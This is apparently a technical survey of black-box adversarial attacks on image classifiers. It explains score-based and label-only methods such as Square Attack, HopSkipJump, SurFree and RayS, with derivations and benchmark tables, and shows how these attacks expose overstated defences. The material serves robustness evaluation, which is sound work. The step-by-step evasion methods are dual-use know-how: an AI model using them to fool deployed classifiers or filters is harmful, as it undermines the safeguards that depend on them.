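The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients and may miss the same adversarial inputs. There is direct evidence of this on MNIST, where Square Attack, the one that doesn't use gradients, matched or beat each of the other three on all nine models that Croce and Hein tested, including the network from the *MNIST Challenge*.

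## Score-based attacks: searching with the model's numerical output

A score-based attacker sees only the numbers that the model returns, usually one probability for each class. The attacker can compute a loss from these numbers for two nearby inputs and compare the losses to tell which input is closer to being misclassified.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to use such comparisons. In gradient estimation, the attacker combines many comparisons into an approximate gradient and takes PGD steps with it. In random search, the attacker tries a random change and keeps it only if the loss improves.

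### Estimating the gradient from queries

The simplest way to estimate the gradient of the loss $L(x)$ at an image $x$ with $d$ values is to treat one value at a time. The attacker queries the model once with the value raised by a small amount $\sigma$ and once with it lowered by $\sigma$, then divides the difference between the two losses by $2\sigma$. A single gradient therefore takes $2d$ queries. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values and needs 6,144 queries. An ImageNet photograph at the common size of $224\times224$ pixels has 150,528 values and needs 301,056.

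*AutoZOOM* (2018) abandoned this method because of its cost and averaged over random directions instead. In the two-sided form of that idea, the attacker draws $q$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$, each a list of $d$ independent numbers from the standard normal distribution, and computes

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_k)-L(x-\sigma u_k)}{2\sigma}\,u_k .$$

The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $u_k$. A direction with a steep rise gets a large weight. If the loss falls along a direction, the weight is negative, which reverses it. The estimate takes $2q$ queries regardless of image size, which is why *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses it against software that reads text from full-resolution document images.

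The smoothing radius $\sigma$ sets how far from $x$ the attacker compares losses. On average, the formula gives the gradient of a smoothed loss,

$$L_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[L(x+\sigma u)\big],$$

which replaces the loss at each point with an average over a cloud of nearby points. Bumps much narrower than $\sigma$ disappear from this average. If the radius is too large, the smoothing also hides small regions that contain adversarial examples.

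If the radius is too small, both queries may return the same number. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this problem with classifiers built from decision trees, whose output is constant within each region of the input space. Inside these regions, changing one input value at a time produced output differences near zero, and the sign of the estimated gradient was little better than noise.

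### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

If the loss is linear over the distance the attacker probes and its gradient $g$ has length 1, the fraction in the formula is exactly $u_k\cdot g$. If the first axis points in the direction of $g$, the fraction equals $u_{k1}$, the first entry of $u_k$.

Along the first axis, the estimate is the average of $q$ squares $u_{k1}^2$, which is about 1. Along each of the other $d-1$ axes, it is the average of $q$ products $u_{k1}u_{kj}$, which has mean zero and variance $1/q$. The squares of these errors add up to about $(d-1)/q$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

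$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d-1)/q}}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+d-1}}\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac qd}\quad\text{when } q\ll d .$$

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, derive the same expression for random directions of length 1.

With 100 directions, or 200 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.18 for a 3,072-value image and 0.026 for a 150,528-value image. The angles are about 80 and 88.5 degrees, so the estimate for the larger image is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 1,000 directions for the small image and 50,000 for the large one.

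A step along the poorer estimate gains 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. The attack can still work, because the errors of successive steps point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the small correct parts add up. Cheng and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, natural evolution strategies (NES), on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes inputs of about 270,000 values. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, it succeeded on 95.5% of images, with an average of 1,718 queries per success. Measuring a single gradient one input value at a time would have taken about 540,000 queries.

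Attackers can increase the cosine by drawing directions from a smaller space that contains much of the gradient's squared length. If the space has $m$ dimensions and contains a share $A^2$ of that squared length, the cosine becomes about $A\sqrt{q/(m+q-1)}$. For example, an attacker might design perturbations at low resolution and enlarge them to fit the image. If a space of 3,072 dimensions contained half the squared length of a 150,528-value gradient, 100 directions would give a cosine of 0.13, nearly five times higher than before.

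Another method favours directions close to the gradient of a substitute model. It requires a substitute whose gradients resemble the target's. By combining the two methods, Cheng and colleagues reduced the average number of queries on Inception-v3 to 649 and raised the success rate to 99.1%.

### Random search: how Square Attack works

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. The best-known example is the method that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ it works as follows:

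1. **Initialisation.** The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. **Proposal.** The attacker picks a square at a random position. For each colour channel, the attacker adds either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to the whole square, then clips the result to the budget and to the range from 0 to 1.
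3. **Acceptance.** One query gives the loss of the new image. The attacker keeps the change if this loss is better than the best so far and otherwise restores the old square. The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong.
4. **Shrinking.** The square starts out covering a fixed share of the image. In a run of 10,000 queries, this share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps.

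The step of $2\varepsilon$ keeps every value at one end of its permitted range. Suppose a pixel value was originally 0.50, the budget is 0.03, and the stripes have moved the value to 0.53. Subtracting 0.06 takes it to 0.47. Adding 0.06 takes it to 0.59, and clipping returns it to 0.53. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this rule because successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually change every value by the full budget.

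With the default starting share of 5%, the square on a $224\times224$ image shrinks from 50 pixels on a side to 3 over the course of the attack. The search therefore makes large changes first and adjusts details later, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size.

An $\ell_2$ budget requires a different proposal, because a larger change in one place leaves less of the budget for the rest of the image. The attacker picks two windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget in the other.

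Square changes work well against convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. If a filter covers $3\times3$ pixels, a change to a $6\times6$ square fills the filter at 16 positions. A $3\times12$ rectangle has the same area but fills it at only 10, and 36 scattered pixels may not fill it anywhere.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 0.05 and 1,000 test images:

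| Changed pixels | Direction of change | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Separate for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | Same within each channel | Random values | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same within each channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

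All five versions fooled the network on every image, so simple random search was enough to defeat this undefended network. The shape of the changes determined how many queries were needed. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also found that attacks using other optimisers needed fewer queries and succeeded more often when they searched over the sizes and positions of squares.

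Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Square Attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 0.3% of images. Bandits, a gradient-estimation attack that reuses information from earlier steps, needed 957 and failed on 3.4%. On VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so the stripes alone were often enough to fool the network. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, whereas decision-based attacks need thousands.

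The mathematical guarantee for this search is limited. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, if the loss is smooth and there is no budget, a version with a separate random direction for each pixel approaches a point where the gradient is zero. That point need not be an adversarial example. The proof does not cover the standard version, which changes each square uniformly, because such a change has no first-order effect if the gradient inside the square alternates in a chessboard pattern.

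### Why queries can succeed where the gradient fails

A function of one variable shows how the gradient can mislead a search that queries would guide correctly. Let

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(1000x).$$

The function rises steadily, with a ripple only 0.01 high. The ripple is so narrow that it dominates the derivative, which ranges from −9 to 11. The derivative is negative wherever $\cos(1000x)<-0.1$, which is about 47% of all points. At these points, an attacker who follows the exact gradient to raise $f$ moves left, although $f$ is higher to the right.

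Suppose the attacker may move $x$ by at most 0.1. Moving the full distance to the right raises $f$ by at least 0.08. Gradient ascent with very small steps climbs to the nearest peak of the ripple, less than 0.004 away, and gains at most 0.023. Larger steps jump over the peaks, but the sign of the derivative at each new point is little better than a random guess at which way to move.

Now replace the derivative with a two-sided difference of radius 0.1:

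$$\frac{f(x+0.1)-f(x-0.1)}{0.2}=1+\frac{0.01\,[\sin(1000x+100)-\sin(1000x-100)]}{0.2}.$$

The two sines differ by at most 2, so the ripple contributes at most $0.02/0.2=0.1$. The estimate therefore stays between 0.9 and 1.1 and has the right sign everywhere. With a radius of 0.0001, the same formula gives values from about −8.98 to 10.98, which are as misleading as the derivative, so queries that are too close together don't help the attacker.

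Random search benefits in the same way. A move of length $s$ to the right changes $f$ by $s$, give or take at most 0.02. If $s$ is greater than 0.02, the attacker always keeps moves to the right and rejects moves to the left.

Tramèr and colleagues used the same principle against the k-Winners-Take-All defence, averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. With that many directions, the cosine formula gives 0.93 for a CIFAR-10 image, if the smoothed loss is roughly linear and the jumps in the original loss add little noise.

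### Experiments in which Square Attack beat PGD

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the score-based Square Attack with gradient-based PGD on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The test instead used an $\ell_2$ budget, under which the network was already known to mask its gradients. Square Attack had one run of at most 10,000 queries per image, while PGD had full access to the gradients and up to 100 random restarts. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack.

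| $\ell_2$ budget | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

At a budget of 2.5, an evaluator who relied on PGD with 100 restarts would have overstated the robust accuracy by at least 33.6 percentage points. The attack's steady improvement with more restarts was a warning that most PGD runs were missing adversarial examples.

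Other query-based attacks did much worse on the same network. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, Bandits left accuracy at 32.4% and SignHunter left it at 94.9%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, and the budget spread evenly over 784 pixels allows only 0.09 per pixel. The network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so its resistance to these smaller changes is unsurprising. Square Attack, by contrast, could concentrate its budget on a few places.

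A second experiment tested two defences that penalise the logits during training. Clean Logit Pairing penalises differences between the logits of different images, and Logit Squeezing penalises large logits. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD used 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. Square Attack again used a single run, this time with up to 20,000 queries.

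| Defence | PGD, 1 run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Logit Pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Clean Logit Pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Logit Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

Square Attack beat a single PGD run on all four models but beat PGD with many restarts on only one. In these tests, following the gradients failed from most starting points but led to adversarial examples from a few. An evaluator with enough computing power could have found most of these examples with PGD.

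Square Attack also improved on the best known attack result for an MNIST model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. White-box attacks had reduced the model's accuracy to 93.33% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and Square Attack reduced it to 92.58%. This took 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. The 0.75-point improvement is small, but researchers had already attacked this standard benchmark with few limits on computation.

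### Choosing a target class during the search

Score-based attacks depend on the choice of loss, as gradient attacks do. SimBA, a random-search method, adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time and keeps the change if the correct class becomes less probable, regardless of which wrong class gains. Tariolle and Yger (2026) argue in *Opportunistic Target Selection* that the search therefore wastes queries by drifting from one wrong class towards another. Their method runs the attack normally for a few steps, then selects the most probable wrong class and tries to raise its probability for the rest of the run.

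The test used 100 images with ResNet-50, a budget of 8/255 and at most 10,000 iterations. The method raised the success rate of SimBA from 43% to 70% and that of Square Attack with cross-entropy loss from 81% to 94%. With a random wrong class as the target, the rates fell to 14% and 53%. In a separate comparison using SimBA, aiming from the start at the class that ranked second on the clean image worked almost as well as the full method (79% against 80%).

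The method mainly helps attacks that use a weaker loss. It did not improve Square Attack with its default margin loss, which already follows the strongest wrong class at every step. In runs of up to 15,000 iterations, the success rate was 98.7% with and without the method. It did not improve Bandits either. On two adversarially trained models, it made no significant difference, because the attack on most images either succeeded within 100 iterations or did not succeed at all.

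Tariolle and Yger say that the margin loss requires access to the logits, but exact probabilities are enough. Softmax divides every class by the same total, which cancels in the difference of the logarithms:

$$\log p_o-\log p_y=z_o-z_y .$$

An attacker who can see both probabilities without rounding can therefore compute the margin loss. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, use this loss to score perturbations. Their attack on a CIFAR-10 network needed an average of 107 queries, compared with 579 when they left out the logarithms.

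### Learned search and diffusion models

RIBA, an attack by Krone and colleagues, trains a very small network for each image to predict a perturbation's score from the queries made so far. It then uses this network to improve the distribution from which it draws the next perturbation, in effect following the gradient of its own approximation to the loss. For each query to the target, RIBA updates the small network 40 times and the distribution 120 times.

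The comparison with Square Attack used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, with a limit of 10,000 queries. ResNet-18 is the CIFAR-10 model, and the other two are ImageNet models. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
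| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3 | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Krone and colleagues suggest that the stripes give Square Attack less of an initial advantage on ViT-B/16 because it is a transformer, which does not process images mainly through small convolutional filters. The medians fit this explanation, but the two ImageNet models also differ in other ways. RIBA's advantage on Inception-v3 was limited to difficult images. On the hardest 5% for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779.

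On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same number as PGD with 10,000 steps. A query-based search can therefore perform about as well as a gradient-based attack on a strong model, although 100 images are too few to reveal a difference of one or two percentage points.

Other work searches for smaller perturbations. Square Attack uses nearly the whole budget from the start, so it gives a poor estimate of the smallest change that would fool a model. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared Square Attack with a method that optimises a smoothed objective, using 100 images from each of three datasets. Square Attack succeeded on every image. The smoothing method matched this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with much smaller perturbations, but succeeded less often on ImageNet.

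Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, search a diffusion model's internal representation of an image instead of its pixels. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. They convert a photograph into the model's noisy internal representation and run the last five denoising steps. Before the first step and after each one, they use a score-based attack to shift the representation towards a wrong label. Each of these six points has a limit of 60 or 120 queries, so an image needs at most 360 or 720.

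The best version of the attack, which estimated the gradient from one-sided differences, reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% on clean images to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. Adding guidance from the diffusion model towards the current second-ranked class lowered the 12.1% to 6.1%, but required one extra query per denoising step and made the images less natural by a standard statistical measure. Guidance without the score-based search left one classifier's accuracy at 85.2%, so the search queries caused most of the drop in accuracy.

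The low accuracies are not comparable with results for a pixel budget, because Chen and colleagues limited only the change to the internal representation. Some pixels may differ from the original by far more than 8/255. The ranking of attacks also changed in this setting. With 720 queries, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 24.1% and SimBA to 70.8%, so both were much less effective than gradient estimation. Chen and colleagues found that changing the whole representation at once worked better than changing small parts of it.

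### Score-based attacks in a white-box test

Much of this research models an outside attacker who pays for each query to a web service, so researchers count queries carefully. An evaluator with full access to the model can use the same attacks to broaden a white-box test, as AutoAttack does with Square Attack.

Unlike the outsider, the evaluator can also run a million queries per image, as in the test of the TRADES model, and read the logits directly instead of rounded probabilities. Each query requires only a forward pass through the network, while a gradient step also requires a backward pass. The most useful attack for the evaluator is the one that finds the most adversarial examples under a high query limit, even if another needs fewer queries on easy images.

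Evaluators sometimes conclude too much from such a comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran SPSA, a gradient-estimation attack, beside PGD on several types of classifier. SPSA was stronger on one type, which is good evidence that PGD had failed there. SPSA was weaker on the others, and the paper concluded that their gradients were not masked. But the paper used only 16 samples per estimate, which for a $28\times28$ image gives a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, and it kept the radius between 0.0001 and 0.001. With these settings, SPSA could easily do worse than PGD even if PGD were missing many adversarial examples.

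*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* interprets a similar result more cautiously. Its randomised CIFAR-10 model had 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack and 76.63% under AutoAttack's version for randomised models. Accuracy was lower under AutoAttack, as one would expect if the gradients were informative. A transfer attack then reduced accuracy below the AutoAttack figure. The paper therefore does not treat the AutoAttack figure as the worst case and says that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

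## Decision-based attacks: searching with the final label alone

A decision-based attacker submits an input and sees only the model's predicted label. Almost every small change to a correctly classified image leaves that label unchanged. A change that brings the image halfway to misclassification produces the same label as a change in the opposite direction, so an attacker who starts at the clean image cannot tell which direction to search.

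Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where they change from right to wrong. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The starting input can be random noise if any wrong label will do, or a photograph from the desired class if the attacker wants a particular label.

This approach is older than research on adversarial examples in neural networks. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces its main ingredients to work from 1997 onwards on removing hidden watermarks from images, where the attacker could only check with a detector whether the mark was still there. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) applies the approach to tabular data. It enlarges random changes to a record until the label flips, then narrows down where it flipped.

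### One classifier, two kinds of access

In a simple example, a classifier takes an input with two values, $a$ and $b$, and changes its label when $3a+4b$ exceeds 10. The original input is $(0,0)$.

Suppose first that the classifier also returns the score $3a+4b-10$. At the original input, the score is −10. A query at $(0.1,0)$ returns −9.7, which gives a slope of 3 along $a$, and another at $(0,0.1)$ returns −9.6, which gives a slope of 4 along $b$. The attacker now has the gradient, $(3,4)$. Because this score is linear, the shortest path to the boundary follows the gradient for a distance of $10/\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=2$, to the point $(1.2,1.6)$.

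With labels alone, the attacker would have learned nothing from those two extra queries, because both would have returned the original label. The attacker therefore starts from a misclassified point, such as $(4,0)$, and runs a binary search on the line back to the original input. The first query, at $(2,0)$, returns the original label, so the boundary lies between 2 and 4. The next queries, at 3, 3.5 and 3.25, narrow the range to between 3.25 and 3.5. After nine queries the range is 0.008 wide, and the attacker keeps its misclassified end, $(3.336,0)$.

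This point is 3.34 from the original, although the nearest boundary point is only 2 away. To get closer, the attacker needs the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. A second binary search, from $(0,4)$, would find the boundary near $(0,2.5)$, and two points determine a straight line. In $d$ dimensions, determining a flat boundary takes $d$ points. For an image with 150,528 values, that would take about 1.4 million queries at nine queries per point, and a real network's boundary is not flat.

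### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. Their Boundary Attack never estimates the normal. Let $x$ be the clean image, $z$ the current misclassified image and $D=\|z-x\|_2$ the distance between them. Each round has two moves:

$$w=x+D\,\frac{z+\delta D u-x}{\|z+\delta D u-x\|_2},\qquad z'=x+(1-\gamma)(w-x).$$

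In the first move, the attacker steps sideways in a random unit direction $u$, then puts the image back at its old distance from $x$. One query checks whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the attacker makes the second move, which takes the image a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards $x$ and gives $z'$. The attacker keeps $z'$ if a second query shows that it is still misclassified.

The attacker also uses the sideways queries to set the step size. If the boundary looks flat at the scale of the step, about half of the sideways moves should keep the wrong label. A much lower share means the step is too large for the local curvature, so the attacker reduces $\delta$. The attacker adjusts $\gamma$ in a similar way and stops when $\gamma$ approaches zero.

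On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient attacks. The median squared change per pixel value was $1.0\times10^{-7}$, compared with $2.2\times10^{-7}$ for the Carlini–Wagner attack and $0.75\times10^{-7}$ for DeepFool. Boundary Attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge, but far fewer to reach a change that people would hardly notice. Brendel and colleagues also fooled a commercial service that recognises brands and celebrities, using only the name it returned. Most of those perturbations were larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

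### HopSkipJump: finding the normal by vote

Boundary Attack discards every proposal that restores the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those outcomes as well. Write $\phi(z)=1$ if the model misclassifies $z$ and $\phi(z)=-1$ if it does not. Starting from a misclassified image, each iteration $t$ of HopSkipJump has three stages:

1. **Boundary search.** A binary search between the misclassified image and the original finds a point $z_t$ just on the misclassified side.
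2. **Vote.** The attacker queries $B$ points at a small radius $r$ around $z_t$, in random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$ of length 1, and computes

$$\hat n=\frac1{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(z_t+ru_b)-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b ,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the $B$ outcomes. Directions that lead to a wrong label count in favour and the others count against. Subtracting the average reduces the noise when the votes split unevenly.

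3. **Step.** The attacker moves to $z_t+\xi\,\hat n/\|\hat n\|_2$, with $\xi=\|z_t-x\|_2/\sqrt t$, and halves $\xi$ until a query returns a wrong label. The next iteration's binary search then brings this point back towards the original.

In the two-variable example, the attacker can query four points at a distance of 0.1 from $(3.336,0)$. Only the points to the right and above are misclassified, so the votes add up to the direction $(1,1)$, about 8 degrees away from the true normal $(3,4)$. A step of length 3.34 leads to about $(5.69,2.36)$, and a binary search from there finds the boundary near $(2.15,0.89)$, at a distance of 2.32. After 24 queries in total, the attacker still has not reached the nearest point.

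The radius must be larger than the distance the binary search leaves between the point and the boundary. The point $(3.336,0)$ lies 0.0016 inside the misclassified region. If the attacker queried points only 0.001 away, all of them would be misclassified and the vote would give no information about the normal. HopSkipJump uses a very small radius on large images to limit the effect of curvature, so its binary search must be very precise. With the default settings for an $\ell_2$ distance, each search takes about 26 queries on a 150,528-value image. The number of votes starts at 100 and grows with $\sqrt t$, so 25,000 queries allow only about 50 steps.

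A vote is a surprisingly good substitute for a measured slope. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive how closely a sum of $q$ votes follows the true direction, if the voting directions are perpendicular to one another and every vote has the right sign. The expected squared cosine of the angle between them is

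$$\frac1d\Big(\frac2\pi(q-1)+1\Big).$$

With exact slopes along the same directions, the squared cosine would be $q/d$. Using votes instead gives about $2/\pi$, or 64%, of that value, so the cosine is about 80% as large. For 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine falls from 0.18 to 0.14. Most of the disadvantage of having only labels comes from having to find the boundary and return to it after every step.

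On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached much smaller distances than Boundary Attack for the same number of queries. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance over 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median distance for this task was still 10.95.

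### SurFree: a search along an arc

While HopSkipJump spends queries on estimating the normal to the decision boundary, its best adversarial example does not improve. Maho and colleagues noticed that a plot of distance against queries therefore has long flat stretches. Their attack, SurFree, skips this estimate and uses its queries to try many directions instead.

Let $u$ be the direction from the original $x$ to the current boundary point, at distance $D$, and let $v$ be a random direction perpendicular to $u$. SurFree tests points on the arc

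$$z(\theta)=x+D\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v).$$

At $\theta=0$ this is the current boundary point. As the angle grows in either direction, the point follows a circle towards the original, and its distance from the original shrinks to $D\cos\theta$. Maho and colleagues chose this arc because, if the boundary is flat, points on the arc have the best chance of being misclassified at any given distance. A flat boundary also divides the arc at a single angle, so a binary search can find the closest misclassified point on it.

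The attacker first tries a few positive and negative angles, starting with the largest. If none gives a wrong label, the attacker replaces $v$ with another direction. If one does, a binary search finds how far the angle can grow while the label stays wrong. In the two-variable example, $u$ is $(1,0)$ and $v$ can be $(0,1)$. A search over the whole arc would end at 53.1 degrees, at the nearest point $(1.2,1.6)$. An image has thousands of perpendicular directions, and each usually brings only a small gain.

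Maho and colleagues tested SurFree on 350 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet-18. Within 500 queries, it found an adversarial example at an $\ell_2$ distance of 10 or less for 44% of them, compared with 13% for HopSkipJump and 32% for QEBA, which takes HopSkipJump's votes among low-frequency patterns only. QEBA overtook SurFree at about 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. An accurate estimate of the normal is worth the queries it takes if the attacker can make enough of them.

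SurFree's results depended heavily on how it drew its random directions. After 1,000 queries, its mean distance was 17.20 when it drew them pixel by pixel, and 10.22 when it drew them from the lower-frequency half of the patterns that JPEG compression uses and matched their strength to the image's content.

### RayS: a search over sign patterns

These attacks mainly aim at a small $\ell_2$ distance, although HopSkipJump also has an $\ell_\infty$ version. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, designed an attack for $\ell_\infty$ budgets, which most robustness tests use. Like Square Attack, RayS changes every value by the same amount and decides only whether each one goes up or down. For a pattern $s$ of $d$ signs, let

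$$g(s)=\min\{r>0:\ f(x+rs)\ne y\},\qquad s\in\{-1,1\}^d,$$

be the smallest change per value that produces a wrong label. The attack looks for the pattern with the smallest $g(s)$ and succeeds if that is within the budget.

RayS starts with all signs positive and measures the distance to the boundary with a binary search. It then flips the signs of the whole pattern, of each half, of each quarter and so on, keeping every flip that shortens this distance. It tries large blocks first because neighbouring pixels often need changes of the same sign.

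Most flips require only one query. RayS first checks the label at the best distance found so far. If the label is correct there, the new pattern is no improvement and RayS discards it. RayS runs a binary search for the new, shorter distance only if the label is wrong.

In the two-variable example, the pattern $(1,1)$ reaches the boundary at $r=10/7\approx1.43$. Flipping the first sign gives the point $(-1.43,1.43)$, where $3a+4b$ is only 1.43, so one query rules out that flip. Another query rules out flipping the second sign. The attacker has found the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation here, but in general, given enough queries, RayS guarantees only that no single flip would improve the result.

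*ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by comparing two candidate patterns at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that pattern reaches the decision boundary at a shorter distance, so the attacker doesn't need to measure either distance exactly.

### Score-based and decision-based attacks compared

| | Score-based attack | Decision-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting point | The clean image or a point within the budget | A misclassified input, often far outside the budget |
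| Result of one query | A number that can guide the search anywhere | A label that helps only near the boundary |
| Objective | The highest loss within a fixed budget | The smallest distance at which the label is wrong |
| Effect of random outputs | Noise in the comparisons, which averaging reduces | Wrong turns in the binary search and wrong votes |
| Effect of changing scores but not the top label | Can mislead the search | None |

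Scores remain more informative than labels even at the boundary. *GSBA^K* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker wants three classes, with probabilities 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, to rank highest. One small change lowers all three probabilities by 0.01 and another raises them by 0.01, but both leave the three classes on top. An attacker who sees only whether these classes rank highest counts the two changes as equally good.

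Because the objectives differ, a score-based attack with a budget of 8/255 measures robust accuracy at that budget only. A decision-based attack finds a distance for each image, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at every budget. But it may use most of its queries on candidates that are still too far from the original image to fall within the budget of interest.

Square Attack and RayS were both tested on ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, so their query counts can be compared directly. RayS, which uses only labels, succeeded on 99.8% of images with an average of 574 queries and a median of 296. Square Attack needed an average of 73 and a median of 11. These counts depend heavily on the budget. With a smaller budget of 8/255, Tariolle and Yger measured a median of 366 queries for Square Attack on a ResNet-50.

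Chen and Gu also report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of the images in their ResNet-50 test within 10,000 queries. This is hard to reconcile with the results of its developers, Chen and colleagues, who measured a median $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.017 on a ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries. More than half of their images were therefore well within a budget of 0.05. Different settings or images may explain the discrepancy, but RayS's lead over HopSkipJump is probably smaller than Chen and Gu reported.

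If a model's labels are random, one wrong label can make a binary search end in the wrong place. If the query at $(3,0)$ in the example had returned a wrong label by chance, the attacker would have searched between 2 and 3 and ended near 3, which is 0.2 from the boundary. Votes at a radius of 0.1 would then all have returned the original label. The problem is smaller when labels are random only close to the boundary. Chen and colleagues used MNIST to test a defence of this kind, which takes a majority vote over random points around the input. They had to make the binary search coarser, but HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3.

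Changing the scores does not affect a decision-based attack if the top label stays the same. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies all logits by a random factor at each query. Suppose the two-variable classifier scaled its score this way, by 1 at $(0,0)$ and by 1.2 at $(0.1,0)$. A score-based attacker would see −10 and then −11.64, and would conclude that raising $a$ lowers the score. The labels would not change, and the paper acknowledges that its defence does not work against decision-based attacks.

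### Overstated robustness that label-only attacks exposed

Defensive distillation was an early defence that failed in this way. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, dividing the logits of both by a constant. Removing the constant after training makes the logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Gradient attacks that had succeeded on nearly every image then succeeded on 0.5% of them.

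Boundary Attack easily fooled distilled networks. Brendel and colleagues describe the perturbations as fairly similar in size to those for undistilled networks, which is true on MNIST, where they were typically 8% larger. On CIFAR-10 they were about 50% larger, so distillation may have helped a little there, though far less than the gradient attacks had suggested.

The strongest evidence comes from RayS, which Chen and Gu used to attack five defended CIFAR-10 networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, using 1,000 images and up to 40,000 queries per image. The table gives robust accuracy, with PGD run for 100 steps.

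| Defence | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
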